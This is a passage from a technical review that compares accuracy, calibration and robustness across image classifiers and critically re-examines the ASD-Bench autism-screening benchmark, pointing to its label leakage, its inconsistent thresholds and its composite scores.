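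Some models were robust but badly calibrated. Vision-language models, which classify a photograph by matching it to category names, kept all of their accuracy on unfamiliar images, while standard versions of the same networks kept 56% of theirs. But the vision-language models had nearly eight times the calibration error (0.0337 against 0.0044).

### One score for nine qualities

To rank the models, Hesse and colleagues expressed each quality as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model, reversed the sign for calibration error and size, and took a weighted average:

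QUBA score = Σ weight × (model's value − average) / standard deviation, divided by Σ weight

The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four qualities 1 each. This is a compensatory rule, and the results show how much it can forgive:

| Model | QUBA score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 (ranked 1st) | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.0039 |
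| Hiera-B-Plus (2nd) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.0130 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B (3rd) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.0023 |
| ResNet50 (214th) | −0.31 | 0.76 | 0.0021 |

Hiera-B-Plus comes second although its calibration error is six times that of ResNet50, largely because it has excellent class balance.

The ranking hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues recalculated the averages and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models, but it changed completely when they measured adversarial robustness with a stronger attack. Nearly every model then failed, so the standard deviation shrank to 0.03, and the few models trained to resist attacks scored more than 20 standard deviations above the average. These models took the top five places, with accuracies of 0.73 to 0.77. Adversarial robustness supplied most of the winner's score, even with a weight of 1/3. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of attack-resistant models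 with ordinary ones, reports accuracy and robustness separately because any single number leaves out information.

### Re-tests of earlier claims

Hesse and colleagues checked four claims from smaller studies, first on models like those in the original study and then on a broader pool.

| Earlier claim | Models like the original ones | Broader pool |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate models have higher calibration error | Not reproduced: ECE 0.05 for the more accurate of two models, 0.06 for the other | More accurate models have lower calibration error |
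| Adversarial training improves calibration | Reproduced: ECE falls from 0.272 to 0.088 | Calibration error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0068 |
| Longer training worsens calibration | Reproduced: ECE rises from 0.040 to 0.085 or more | Calibration error falls from 0.0044 to 0.0030 or less |
| Robustness to attacks goes with robustness to corrupted and unfamiliar images | Reproduced: correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 | No significant correlation |

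Hesse and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the small pools in earlier work. The evidence for this varies. The claim about accuracy comes from Guo and colleagues (2017), and a re-test on two models can neither confirm nor refute a correlation. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images, appeared to harm calibration in the broader pool, but that result comes from 11 pairs of models, and chance could easily produce the difference (p between 0.1 and 0.2). The change of measure may also explain part of the reversal, because the re-tests on similar models used ECE alone and the broader comparisons used the combined error.

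The same 11 pairs show a much clearer loss of accuracy, which fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with adversarial training. The share of accuracy retained under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.52. Yet across all 326 models, accuracy and adversarial robustness were positively correlated. A correlation across existing models therefore doesn't predict what will happen when a developer changes one of them.

The fourth result matters most when judging a claim that a model is "robust", because a model that resists adversarial attacks may still fail on a blurred scan. One set of training recipes raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to as much as 0.47, but robustness to corrupted images fell from 0.50 to about 0.06.

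### How the choice of models creates or removes a correlation

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, examined 117,702 small networks, covering 39,234 designs each trained separately on three image collections. For 6,466 of the designs, they compared ECE with several measures of robustness, using small photographs in ten categories. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, every robustness measure correlated strongly with ECE. Among the 4,000 most accurate, most of these correlations disappeared, though robustness to one standard attack still correlated with ECE. Similarly, the more accurate networks were better calibrated among those with an accuracy above 90%, but not in the full set.

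Among the best networks, the link between accuracy and calibration may be partly arithmetic. A network that is always 98% confident and is right 94% of the time has an ECE of 0.04. If its accuracy rises to 96% and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls to 0.02. In a wider pool of networks, confidence can vary as much as accuracy, and the link then no longer holds.

Tao and colleagues suspect that "survivorship bias" explains the older belief that larger networks are worse calibrated, because researchers tend to ignore designs that perform poorly. In their data, as network size increased, calibration worsened and then improved on one image collection but only worsened on another.

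Mixing different kinds of models can also reverse a correlation, as in this invented example:

| Training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Small set | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Small set | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Small set | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Large set | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Large set | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Large set | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Within each group, more accurate models are worse calibrated. Across all six models, however, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.54, so more accurate models appear better calibrated. Differences in training data could produce this reversal in practice. In comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, convolutional networks (an older type of image model) trained on a larger collection had higher accuracy than those trained on a smaller one, 0.84 against 0.82, and about half the calibration error. Within each network type, calibration error rose with accuracy among convolutional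 networks and fell with it among transformers, a newer type, but neither trend was statistically significant.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) removed such group differences before calculating correlations. It sorted more than 500 models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. The models classified wildlife photographs, satellite images or microscope images of tissue. For most pairs of qualities, one explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that, on all three tasks, models more robust to distribution shift were also better calibrated. That link may partly result from how calibration was scored, because the score included ECE on the shifted data.

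Corso and colleagues also found methods that improved several qualities at once. Ensembling, which combines the outputs of several models, raised accuracy, robustness and calibration. This is good evidence that improving one of the three does not have to worsen another.

But a careless selection of models can also hide a real trade-off. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues used the same tissue images as Corso. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further training slightly raised accuracy on familiar slides and lowered it on slides from elsewhere. The trade-off was no longer visible when they plotted all ten networks on one chart and included only the models with ten passes. They attribute the trade-off to features,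 such as a background, that predict the right answer in one place and the wrong one in another, and that a model relies on more with further training. A developer who keeps the version most accurate on familiar data will then discard the most robust one.

Even if accuracy and good calibration were strongly correlated, a hospital would still have to choose between them, because on the Pareto front for accuracy and ECE a more accurate model is always worse calibrated. Tao and colleagues searched automatically for good network designs. Using accuracy alone as the score, one search method found networks with an accuracy of 93.9% and an ECE of 0.042. With a score that favoured calibration, the same method found networks with an accuracy of 93.6% and an ECE of 0.039. The trade-off among the best networks was small, and it did not appear with one of the three search methods.

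### Recalibration can reverse the order

Some apparent trade-offs between accuracy and calibration disappear after recalibration. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared six networks on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. ConvNeXt's ECE fell to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt was better on both measures. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between networks' ECE before and after temperature scaling. A hospital that plans to recalibrate should therefore compare models after recalibration.

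That advice assumes that the patients stay similar. The recent networks in Hekler's study were underconfident: they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Corrupting the images lowered accuracy more than confidence, which partly cancelled the underconfidence and improved the ECE. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the loss of accuracy. At the two most severe levels of corruption, one network's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

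In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report a similar conflict under real shifts, such as a change of scanner. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on unshifted data. Ensembling improved calibration on both, as did starting from a large pretrained network instead of training from scratch.

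### What carries over to clinical data

Tests on medical images also show no sign of a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, and found that the relationship between the two properties depended on the model and the calibration method. They describe a trade-off among six ways of adapting a model to retinal photographs, but the least accurate of the six (about 66%) also had the worst ECE (about 0.23).

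How well a calibration method performed on one dataset did little to predict how well it performed on another. For each model, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar data and again on data from a different source. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06. Any single comparison of only seven methods is weak evidence, but the average suggests that the best calibration method at one hospital may be no better than the others at another.

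Accuracy rankings may be more stable than calibration rankings when training data are scarce. Another study titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), this one on satellite images, ranked the same models after training on 75% and on 1% of the available data. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for calibration. If the same holds for clinical data, a hospital with few patients can learn less from published calibration results than from published accuracy results.

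Findings about particular network types transfer less well. Transformers matched or beat convolutional networks on nearly every quality in Hesse's study, but Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks consistently better calibrated on four sets of biomedical images.

None of these studies used patient records. Most of them measure calibration by checking a model's confidence in its chosen category, whereas a doctor needs the risk of disease. Suppose a model gives half of all patients a 10% risk when the true figure is 20%, and the other half 90% when the true figure is 100%. Its confidence in its chosen answer (healthy for the first half, ill for the second) is always 90%. That answer is right for 80% of the first half and 100% of the second, or 90% overall, so the model's ECE measured this way is zero, even though it underestimates everyone's risk by 10 percentage points.

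Image classification also differs from prognosis in how accurate a model can be. What a photograph shows is usually clear, so a better network can approach perfect accuracy, and its calibration error may shrink as a result. Medical records leave it uncertain whether a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, so even the best possible model based on them would have to give most patients intermediate risks. A gain in AUC would not bring those predictions closer to the patients' true risks.

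## ASD-Bench: seventeen autism-screening models on four axes

*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, May 2026) compares the accuracy, calibration and robustness of 17 models that predict autism from ten yes-or-no answers to a clinical questionnaire. Many of the labels that the models predict are calculated from those same ten answers, so the results need careful reading.

### The questionnaires and the models

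The AQ-10 is a short form that helps doctors decide whom to refer for an autism assessment. It asks, for example, whether a person enjoys social chit-chat or gets very upset when a routine changes. Each answer that points towards autism scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. A total of 6 or more suggests elevated autistic traits. The benchmark has 4,068 completed forms:

| Age group | Records | Positive labels | People in the test set |
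|---|---|---|---|
| Children (1–11) | 2,514 | about 60% | about 503 |
| Adolescents (12–16) | 818 | about 53% | about 164 |
| Adults (17–64) | 736 | about 26% | about 148 |

The records come from two public collections gathered through a phone app called ASDTests. The app's developer, Fadi Thabtah, placed one in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and the other came from the University of Arkansas. The two overlapped so much that Singh and colleagues removed 380 duplicate adult records, equal to 54% of the 704 in Thabtah's *Autism Screening Adult* (2017). Few of the child records can have come from UCI, because Thabtah's *Autistic Spectrum Disorder Screening Data for Children* has only 292.

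ASD-Bench tests eight types of model twice, once with default settings and once tuned. Four are standard methods: logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees), and AdaBoost and XGBoost (which add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). The other four are neural networks: the MLP, which is a simple network, and TabNet, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which are designed for tabular data. The seventeenth model, TabPFN, is a neural network its developers trained in advance on artificial tables. It takes the training records as part of its input and predicts from them without tuning.

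Singh and colleagues trained the models separately for each age group on 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%. They used a single random split and no significance tests, so small differences mean little. Among the 148 adults, an F1 of 0.961 instead of 1.000 amounts to three errors.

### Labels calculated from the answers

*Early diagnosis of autism across developmental stages* reports that, in the UCI files, the app added up the ten answers and assigned the label from the total, with a cut-off of 6. OpenML, another dataset repository, also describes the adult score as automatically computed. A positive label therefore does not mean that a clinician diagnosed autism. In *A New Machine Learning Model based on Induction of Rules*, Thabtah and Peebles (2019) removed the total from the predictors because it might bias the results, but a model that has all ten answers can still compute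 it.

Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, checked the rule on 6,075 AQ-10 records from another public release of Thabtah's data. All 1,804 people with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 of the 4,271 with a negative label. A cut-off of 7 for some of the records would produce this pattern, though they did not test that explanation. They conclude that the near-perfect accuracy in earlier studies of these data is due to leakage, meaning that the predictors contain the information that determines the label.

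ASD-Bench's results suggest that the adult labels follow a scoring rule exactly. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each answer, so it can reproduce any cut-off on the total score. It classified all 148 adults in the test set correctly, as did nine other configurations. For children, however, its AUC was only 0.884, which could not happen if every label came from the same cut-off on the same total. Many of the children's labels must follow a different rule or be wrong, but the documentation does not show which. The Kaggle dataset *ASD Children Traits* is credited to the same Arkansas department, but its description does not explain how the labels were assigned, and it may not be the collection in the benchmark.

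Predicting a questionnaire total is easier than predicting a diagnosis. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (Sollis, Wall and Washington, 2025) describes two models for a similar questionnaire for toddlers, one trained on data from New Zealand and the other on data from Saudi Arabia. Each model used four of the ten questions to predict whether the full total exceeded the cut-off. When each was tested on the other country's data, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.95. For clinical diagnoses in 252 Polish toddlers, the AUCs fell to 0.85 and 0.87. The change of country may explain some of the fall, but the task was also harder, since even a model trained on the Polish diagnoses reached only 0.91.

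Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their labels come from questionnaires and call their results a proof of concept. They had no data from an independent clinic or a different questionnaire. The benchmark therefore compares how models behave on one dataset, but it cannot show how well any of them would detect autism.

### What the four axes measure

The first axis is predictive performance, which includes accuracy, F1 and AUC. The second is calibration, measured mainly by ECE and the Brier score. As with the image classifiers, the ECE formula uses a model's confidence in its chosen answer, so it can miss errors in the predicted risk.

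The third axis, interpretability, covers which answers influence the predictions, and it is more useful for understanding the questions than for choosing a model. Question 9, on social chit-chat, had the most influence for children but ranked eighth for adolescents. Singh and colleagues suggest that adolescents may learn to mask social difficulties. The two groups may also have been asked different questions. ASD-Bench prints one list for all ages, but Thabtah and Peebles describe separate child, adolescent and adult versions in the app.

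The fourth axis is robustness to altered answers, measured by a score R:

R = 1 − average of (accuracy on the original answers − accuracy on the altered answers)

The average covers three kinds of test, each at three levels:

- **Flipped answers:** a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers change from yes to no or from no to yes.
- **Gaussian noise:** a random number, typically around 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in size, changes each answer, and the result stays between 0 and 1.
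- **Removed features:** the one, two or three most important answers become 0.

R measures stability regardless of quality. A model that labelled everyone positive would lose no accuracy and score a perfect 1. The tests also use the same people throughout, so R does not measure robustness to a new clinic, a different population or a later year.

Removing a feature sets it to 0, which the model reads as an answer pointing away from autism, not as a blank. This makes people look less autistic, so it mainly causes missed cases. R gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, although Singh and colleagues weight missed cases five times as heavily elsewhere in the benchmark.

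### Different winners on different measures

The results for children show the disagreement most clearly:

| Model | F1 | AUC | ECE | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, tuned | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.022 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.912 | 0.958 | 0.022 | 0.815 |
| TabPFN | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.024 | 0.763 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.909 | 0.954 | 0.037 | 0.900 |
| Random forest, default | 0.908 | 0.957 | 0.018 | 0.887 |
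| AdaBoost, default | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.190 | 0.954 |
| TabNet, default | 0.864 | 0.938 | 0.056 | 0.951 |

TabTransformer has the best F1, TabPFN the best AUC, the default random forest the best ECE and AdaBoost the best robustness score (R). TabPFN also has the worst R of all 17 configurations. The first five models are too close on F1 and AUC to rank using one split of 503 children, but their R ranges from 0.763 to 0.900. AdaBoost and TabNet are more robust than the rest but clearly less accurate.

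Tuning sometimes improved a model's AUC or F1 but worsened its calibration. For children, it raised AdaBoost's AUC from 0.884 to 0.956 but also its ECE from 0.190 to 0.260. For adolescents, it raised logistic regression's F1 from 0.761 to 0.798 but also its ECE from 0.053 to 0.184.

AdaBoost's results for adults are the benchmark's main example of good accuracy with bad calibration. Its F1 was 1.000 and its ECE was 0.302. Every prediction was correct, so the ECE is the amount by which the model's average confidence fell short of 100%. Its average confidence was therefore about 70%. Singh and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to boosting's tendency to amplify confidence, but AdaBoost's confidence was too low. They recommend recalibration, which should work well when the ranking is already perfect, but they did not try it.

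TabTransformer, by contrast, had an ECE of 0.0000002 for adults, which means it gave everyone a probability very close to 0 or 1 and classified them all correctly. That is possible when the label is a sum of the inputs. But a model with a true error rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 148 people, so the test is too small to justify such extreme probabilities.

Predictions for adolescents appear to be the worst calibrated, but this is partly because the test set is small. The best ECE for adolescents was 0.053, compared with 0.018 for children. If the 164 adolescents were split evenly into five bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. For the 503 children, it would be about 0.03. Several of the adolescent models, with ECEs of 0.07 to 0.08, may therefore be better calibrated than they seem.

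### How noise dominates the robustness score

Most of the differences in R come from the Gaussian noise. It cost tuned XGBoost 0.344 of its accuracy on children, on average, and the default random forest only 0.006. The effect of the other two kinds of test follows from R. Tuned XGBoost lost 0.185 on average over nine tests, or 1.665 in total. Noise accounts for 3 × 0.344 = 1.032 of that, which leaves 0.633 for the other six tests, or about 0.11 each. The same calculation for the other models gives:

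| Model (children) | Accuracy lost to noise | Average loss to flips and removals |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, default | 0.000 | 0.07 |
| TabNet, default | −0.002 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.344 | 0.11 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| TabPFN | 0.382 | 0.16 |
| Random forest, default | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| TabTransformer, tuned | 0.332 | 0.18 |

Without the noise tests, tuned XGBoost is more robust than either random forest, and TabPFN is about as robust as the random forests. Noise is also the least realistic of the three tests. Flipping an answer imitates a mistake someone could make when filling in the form, such as misreading a question or ticking the wrong box. Noise produces values like 0.87, which an app that accepts only yes or no would never pass to a model.

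Singh and colleagues attribute the noise results to model type. Decision trees change their output only when an input crosses a cut-off, whereas deep networks can amplify small changes. But XGBoost, which consists of trees, lost as much as the transformers, while the MLP, a neural network, lost only 0.008. The position of the cut-offs may matter more. A tree that separates no (0) from yes (1) at 0.5 ignores most small changes, but one with its cut-off at 1 treats a yes that noise has reduced to 0.95 as a no. Singh and colleagues do not report where XGBoost's cut-offs fell.

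The adult results also suggest a fault in how some models handled fractional values. TabPFN's accuracy fell by an average of 0.264 under noise, equivalent to 39 of the 148 people in the test set. The precision and recall reported for TabNet imply that 39 people in the test set had a positive label. TabPFN's accuracy therefore fell as much as if it had labelled everyone negative, even though the average includes the mildest noise. Accuracy fell by 0.243, or 36 people, for tuned XGBoost and both tuned transformers.

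With noise excluded, AdaBoost, TabPFN, the tuned TabTransformer and the tuned FT-Transformer all lose the same amount on adults, about 0.12 per test, as expected if all four had learned the scoring rule. Flipping the answers of a person near the cut-off can move their total across it, and a model that follows the rule then changes its prediction. The benchmark counts this as an error because it keeps the original label. Much of the measured loss of robustness on adults therefore comes from models scoring the changed answers correctly.

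### The Heuristic Aggregate Penalty

Singh and colleagues also propose a single score, the Heuristic Aggregate Penalty (HAP), to reflect the fact that missing a case is worse than an unnecessary referral. They divide the data into five parts, or folds, and test a model on each part after training it on the others. The cost in each fold is

C = (10 × false negatives + 2 × false positives) / people in the fold

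and the penalty, for which lower is better, is

HAP = average of C + λ × variance of C, with λ = 1

If a model makes 4 false negatives and 10 false positives in every fold of 100 people, its cost is (40 + 20)/100 = 0.60 each time, so the variance is zero and HAP is 0.60. A less consistent model also makes 10 false positives in each fold, but it makes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 false negatives across the five folds. Its costs range from 0.40 to 0.80, with the same average of 0.60 but a variance of 0.02, so HAP is 0.62. That increase of 0.02 equals the cost of one extra false positive per 100 people.

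How much the variance affects the score depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Variance is in squared units, so it does not share a scale with the average, although Singh and colleagues defend λ = 1 partly by saying that it does. With weights of 100 and 20 in place of 10 and 2, the two models in the example would score 6.0 and 8.0. The inconsistent model would be 33% worse instead of 3% worse, even though the ratio of the weights is the same. The variance also comes from random divisions of one dataset, so it does not measure whether a model would perform consistently at different clinics, contrary to what Singh and colleagues suggest.

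HAP counts errors after a model has turned each probability into a yes or a no, so miscalibration affects it only if it moves someone across the decision threshold. AdaBoost has a perfect HAP of 0.000 for adults despite an ECE of 0.302. Singh and colleagues attribute AdaBoost's poor HAP for children to miscalibration that inflates the variance, but the HAP formula cannot show this.

HAP assigns a harm of 2 to a false positive and a benefit of 10 to catching a case, which implies a decision threshold of 2/(2 + 10) = 1/6, or about 17%. Ben Ammar and Karamti reached a similar figure by trying different thresholds on an XGBoost model that used only age, sex and medical history. The best threshold was 0.14 when a missed case was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, compared with 0.48 when the two were weighted equally.

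ASD-Bench does not state which threshold it used. The usual default is 0.5, and the HAP results suggest that the threshold was too high for the stated error weights. If a clinic referred every child, it would miss no cases, and the 40% with a negative label would be false positives, giving a HAP of about 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. The best model, TabPFN, scored 0.803, so by this measure none of the 17 configurations did better than referring every child.

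Referring every adolescent would give a cost of about 0.94, while the best models had a cost of 2.073. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the test results. Even if all of TabPFN's errors on the test set were false negatives, its F1 of 0.837 would imply a cost of no more than about 1.5. Either the models did much worse in cross-validation or the calculation contains an error.

Singh and colleagues varied the cost ratio from 1:1 to 20:1 and found that the models' ranking barely changed. They say each clinic can adjust the weights. But a clinic that changes this ratio should also change the threshold, and the benchmark includes no results at other thresholds.

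If AdaBoost's confidence is similar for both groups of adults, it gives those with a negative label a predicted risk of about 30%. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies them all correctly, but at 1/6 it would refer most of them. Referring all 109 in the test set would raise the cost from zero to 2 × 109/148, or about 1.5. Recalibration would prevent this by moving their predicted risks towards zero.

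Good calibration on these records would not carry over to routine screening, because positive labels are far more common in the benchmark than autism is in the population. Sollis and colleagues cite a US prevalence of 1 in 31 among eight-year-olds. If the children's labels were true diagnoses and only the prevalence differed, correcting for label shift would multiply each child's predicted odds by (1/30) / (60/40), or 1/45. A predicted risk of 90%, which is odds of 9, would become odds of 0.2, or a risk of 1/6, which only just reaches the threshold for referral.

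## How ASD-Bench decides which models are viable, checked against its tables

Singh and colleagues also use their measurements to decide which models a clinic could deploy. They sort nine of the 17 configurations into two panels, with seven viable models in one and two non-viable models in the other, and argue that a model with a weakness in robustness can still be viable if its calibration is good. They report F1, ECE and the robustness score R for all nine in each age group, so readers can check the sorting.

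### Two panels and the rule behind them

Panel A contains the viable models: the default MLP, the default TabNet, both versions of the random forest, TabPFN, and the tuned TabTransformer and XGBoost. Panel B contains the default AdaBoost and the tuned FT-Transformer. The supplementary material covers the remaining eight configurations, which Singh and colleagues call mid-tier.

Singh and colleagues combine several kinds of rule in their screen. They exclude AdaBoost for failing a minimum standard of calibration, because its ECE is above 0.05 in every age group, even though its R is among the highest. They exclude FT-Transformer by dominance, saying that models in Panel A beat it and that it has no compensating advantage on any other axis. They also apply a compensatory rule, keeping the less robust models in Panel A on the grounds that "moderate robustness with strong calibration remains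 deployable". They rate an R of 0.88 or more as high and an R below 0.82 as a critical risk, so moderate means anything in between. Their example is tuned XGBoost, with an R of 0.837, an ECE of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.912.

ASD-Bench also says that a hospital can reduce a model's sensitivity to noise without retraining it. But the first remedy it lists is adversarial training, which is a form of retraining. Another is abstention, which sends uncertain cases to a clinician and helps only if the model becomes less confident when noise makes it wrong. The paper tests none of these remedies.

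### The Pareto front for each age group

The table shows which of the nine models are on the Pareto front for adults, judged by F1, ECE and R.

| Model (adults) | Panel | F1 | ECE | R | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, default | A | 0.961 | 0.041 | 0.933 | none |
| Random forest, default | A | 0.961 | 0.026 | 0.915 | none |
| TabTransformer, tuned | A | 1.000 | 0.0000002 | 0.840 | none |
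| AdaBoost, default | B | 1.000 | 0.302 | 0.920 | none |
| TabNet, default | A | 0.940 | 0.042 | 0.924 | MLP |
| Random forest, tuned | A | 0.961 | 0.046 | 0.922 | MLP |
| TabPFN | A | 1.000 | 0.0033 | 0.833 | TabTransformer |
| XGBoost, tuned | A | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.837 | TabTransformer, FT-Transformer |
| FT-Transformer, tuned | B | 1.000 | 0.0045 | 0.840 | TabTransformer |

AdaBoost is on the Pareto front because no other model with a perfect F1 has an R near its 0.920. Since no model dominates it, only the calibration floor justifies rejecting it for adults. Four of the seven models in Panel A are off the front, including tuned XGBoost, the example of an acceptable trade-off. FT-Transformer, which the screen rejects, has the same F1 as XGBoost, a lower ECE and a slightly higher R.

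For children, seven of the nine models are on the front. Tuned XGBoost dominates the other two, TabPFN and FT-Transformer. AdaBoost is on the front again, but narrowly. TabNet is much better calibrated and trails AdaBoost by 0.003 on both F1 and R, so a few different answers could have put TabNet ahead on all three measures.

For adolescents, the front consists of the MLP, TabNet, both random forests and TabPFN. The default random forest dominates TabTransformer, XGBoost, AdaBoost and FT-Transformer, the other four models. AdaBoost matches the default forest's R of 0.940 but has a lower F1 (0.761 against 0.803) and more than twice the ECE, so dominance alone would be enough to reject it for adolescents.

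FT-Transformer is the only model off the front in all three age groups, which supports its exclusion. This support weakens when AUC is added as a fourth measure, because FT-Transformer is then on the front for children. Its AUC of 0.962 in that group is second only to TabPFN's 0.963, and TabPFN is less robust. All nine models are then on the front for children, so dominance rules out none of them. Adding AUC changes nothing for adults or adolescents.

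The case against FT-Transformer for adults also depends on a doubtful ECE. TabTransformer has the same F1, AUC and R, so it dominates FT-Transformer only through its lower ECE. ASD-Bench reports an ECE of 0.0045 and an average confidence of 1.000 for FT-Transformer. Since FT-Transformer made no errors, that confidence implies an ECE below 0.001. If the confidence figure is right, the two models are practically tied. Tuned XGBoost has the same problem, with an average confidence of 1.000 and an ECE of 0.014.

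These fronts are based on only the nine models in the panels. Adding the other eight configurations could remove some models from the fronts. For children, for example, the default XGBoost has the same ECE as the default random forest and a slightly higher F1, so it would dominate the random forest if its R were at least as high.

### The tuned XGBoost example

The three figures that Singh and colleagues give for tuned XGBoost come from different age groups. Its R of 0.837 is for adults, and its ECE of 0.022 and F1 of 0.912 are for children.

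| Tuned XGBoost | F1 | ECE | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.837 |
| Children | 0.912 | 0.022 | 0.815 |
| Figures in the example | 0.912 | 0.022 | 0.837 |

With XGBoost's R for children corrected to 0.815, the example no longer illustrates the rule, because the score is below the 0.82 threshold for critical risk. The mistake is easy to miss because the table of robustness scores marks only TabPFN's 0.763 for children as critical, although five scores are below the threshold. ASD-Bench's table of recommendations gives the correct R for XGBoost and still recommends the model for general use with children. It also recommends TabPFN for adolescents, again with an R of 0.815. In practice, ASD-Bench therefore accepts robustness that is critical by its own threshold.

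A clinic could also avoid the trade by using the default random forest for children, which has a lower ECE than tuned XGBoost (0.018 against 0.022) and a much higher R (0.887 against 0.815). Its F1 is 0.004 lower, equivalent to two or three more errors among 503 children, and its AUC is 0.001 lower. It therefore does not dominate XGBoost, but few clinics would choose XGBoost over it if they trusted all the figures.

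There is reason to doubt the published ECEs. A model's ECE can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. With 60% of the children labelled positive, tuned XGBoost's F1 of 0.912 implies an accuracy of at least 88.4%. Its average confidence was 84.8%, so its ECE should be at least 0.036. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.037 for the random forest. Both minimums are well above the published values, so the confidence figures and the ECEs can't come from the same predictions unless F1 was calculated at an unusual threshold.

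The random forest's lead in robustness also comes entirely from the unrealistic noise tests. Without them, tuned XGBoost is more robust than the random forest and dominates four of the nine models for children: the MLP, the tuned random forest, TabPFN and FT-Transformer. It also joins the front for adolescents. This is a better argument for XGBoost than the one Singh and colleagues make, because it is based on the model's robustness to realistic mistakes and doesn't depend on making an allowance for its calibration.

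### Where the limits came from

Singh and colleagues credit the ECE limit of 0.05 to Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper on calibration, but that paper sets no such limit and never mentions ECE. It suggests a minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative labels for a calibration curve. The test set for children, with roughly 300 positive and 200 negative labels, just about meets this minimum, but the test sets for adolescents (about 87 and 77) and adults (39 and 109) fall short of it.

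Applied consistently, the 0.05 limit would reject many more models than AdaBoost. All 17 configurations exceed it for adolescents, where the lowest ECE is 0.053, and TabNet, from Panel A, also exceeds it for children. Singh and colleagues may have meant to reject only models that exceed the limit in every age group, which only the two versions of AdaBoost do. But they train a separate model for each age group, so good calibration in the adult model doesn't justify accepting the adolescent model.

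Elsewhere in the benchmark, an ECE is critical only above 0.12. Singh and colleagues say they chose this limit from the results, because it is about one standard deviation above the average ECE and falls in a natural gap between good and bad models. The published results support neither reason. Across the 51 published ECEs, one standard deviation above the average is 0.146. The gap runs from 0.106 to 0.118, so 0.12 is above it, and the gap is barely wider than the one between 0.056 and 0.067. The default logistic regression has an ECE of 0.118 for children, which places it with the bad models but within the limit. Singh and colleagues exclude it from one table "as a precaution".

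The limits for R also came from the results. ASD-Bench justifies them by stating that models scoring at least 0.88 lose less than 0.02 of their accuracy to noise, while those below 0.82 lose more than 0.20. But tuned XGBoost scored 0.924 for adolescents and lost 0.152, and tuned TabTransformer scored 0.916 and lost 0.116. All five scores in the moderate band came with losses above 0.23, which is within the range given for scores below 0.82.

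If 0.05 for ECE and 0.82 for R were strict cutoffs, eight of the nine models would pass for adults, including FT-Transformer. None would pass for adolescents. For children, only the MLP and the two random forests would pass, and tuned XGBoost would fail.

AdaBoost fails both ECE limits, since its lowest ECE is 0.157, but rejecting it may be premature. Singh and colleagues call for recalibrating AdaBoost before use, so any ECE limit should apply to the recalibrated model. For adults, AdaBoost ranks everyone correctly and has an R of 0.920. If recalibration fixed its probabilities and left its R unchanged, it would be a stronger candidate than most of Panel A. For children, recalibration would not raise its AUC of 0.884, which is far below the random forests' 0.95 or more.

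### How much ECE arises by chance

A floor on ECE also has to allow for the chance error that even a perfectly calibrated model shows on a small test set. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that this error arises because ECE uses the same cases to estimate the observed frequencies and to measure the gaps between those frequencies and the predicted probabilities.

The size of the effect is simple to estimate. If a bin holds m people and the model is right for a proportion p of them in the long run, the observed proportion varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that:

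expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

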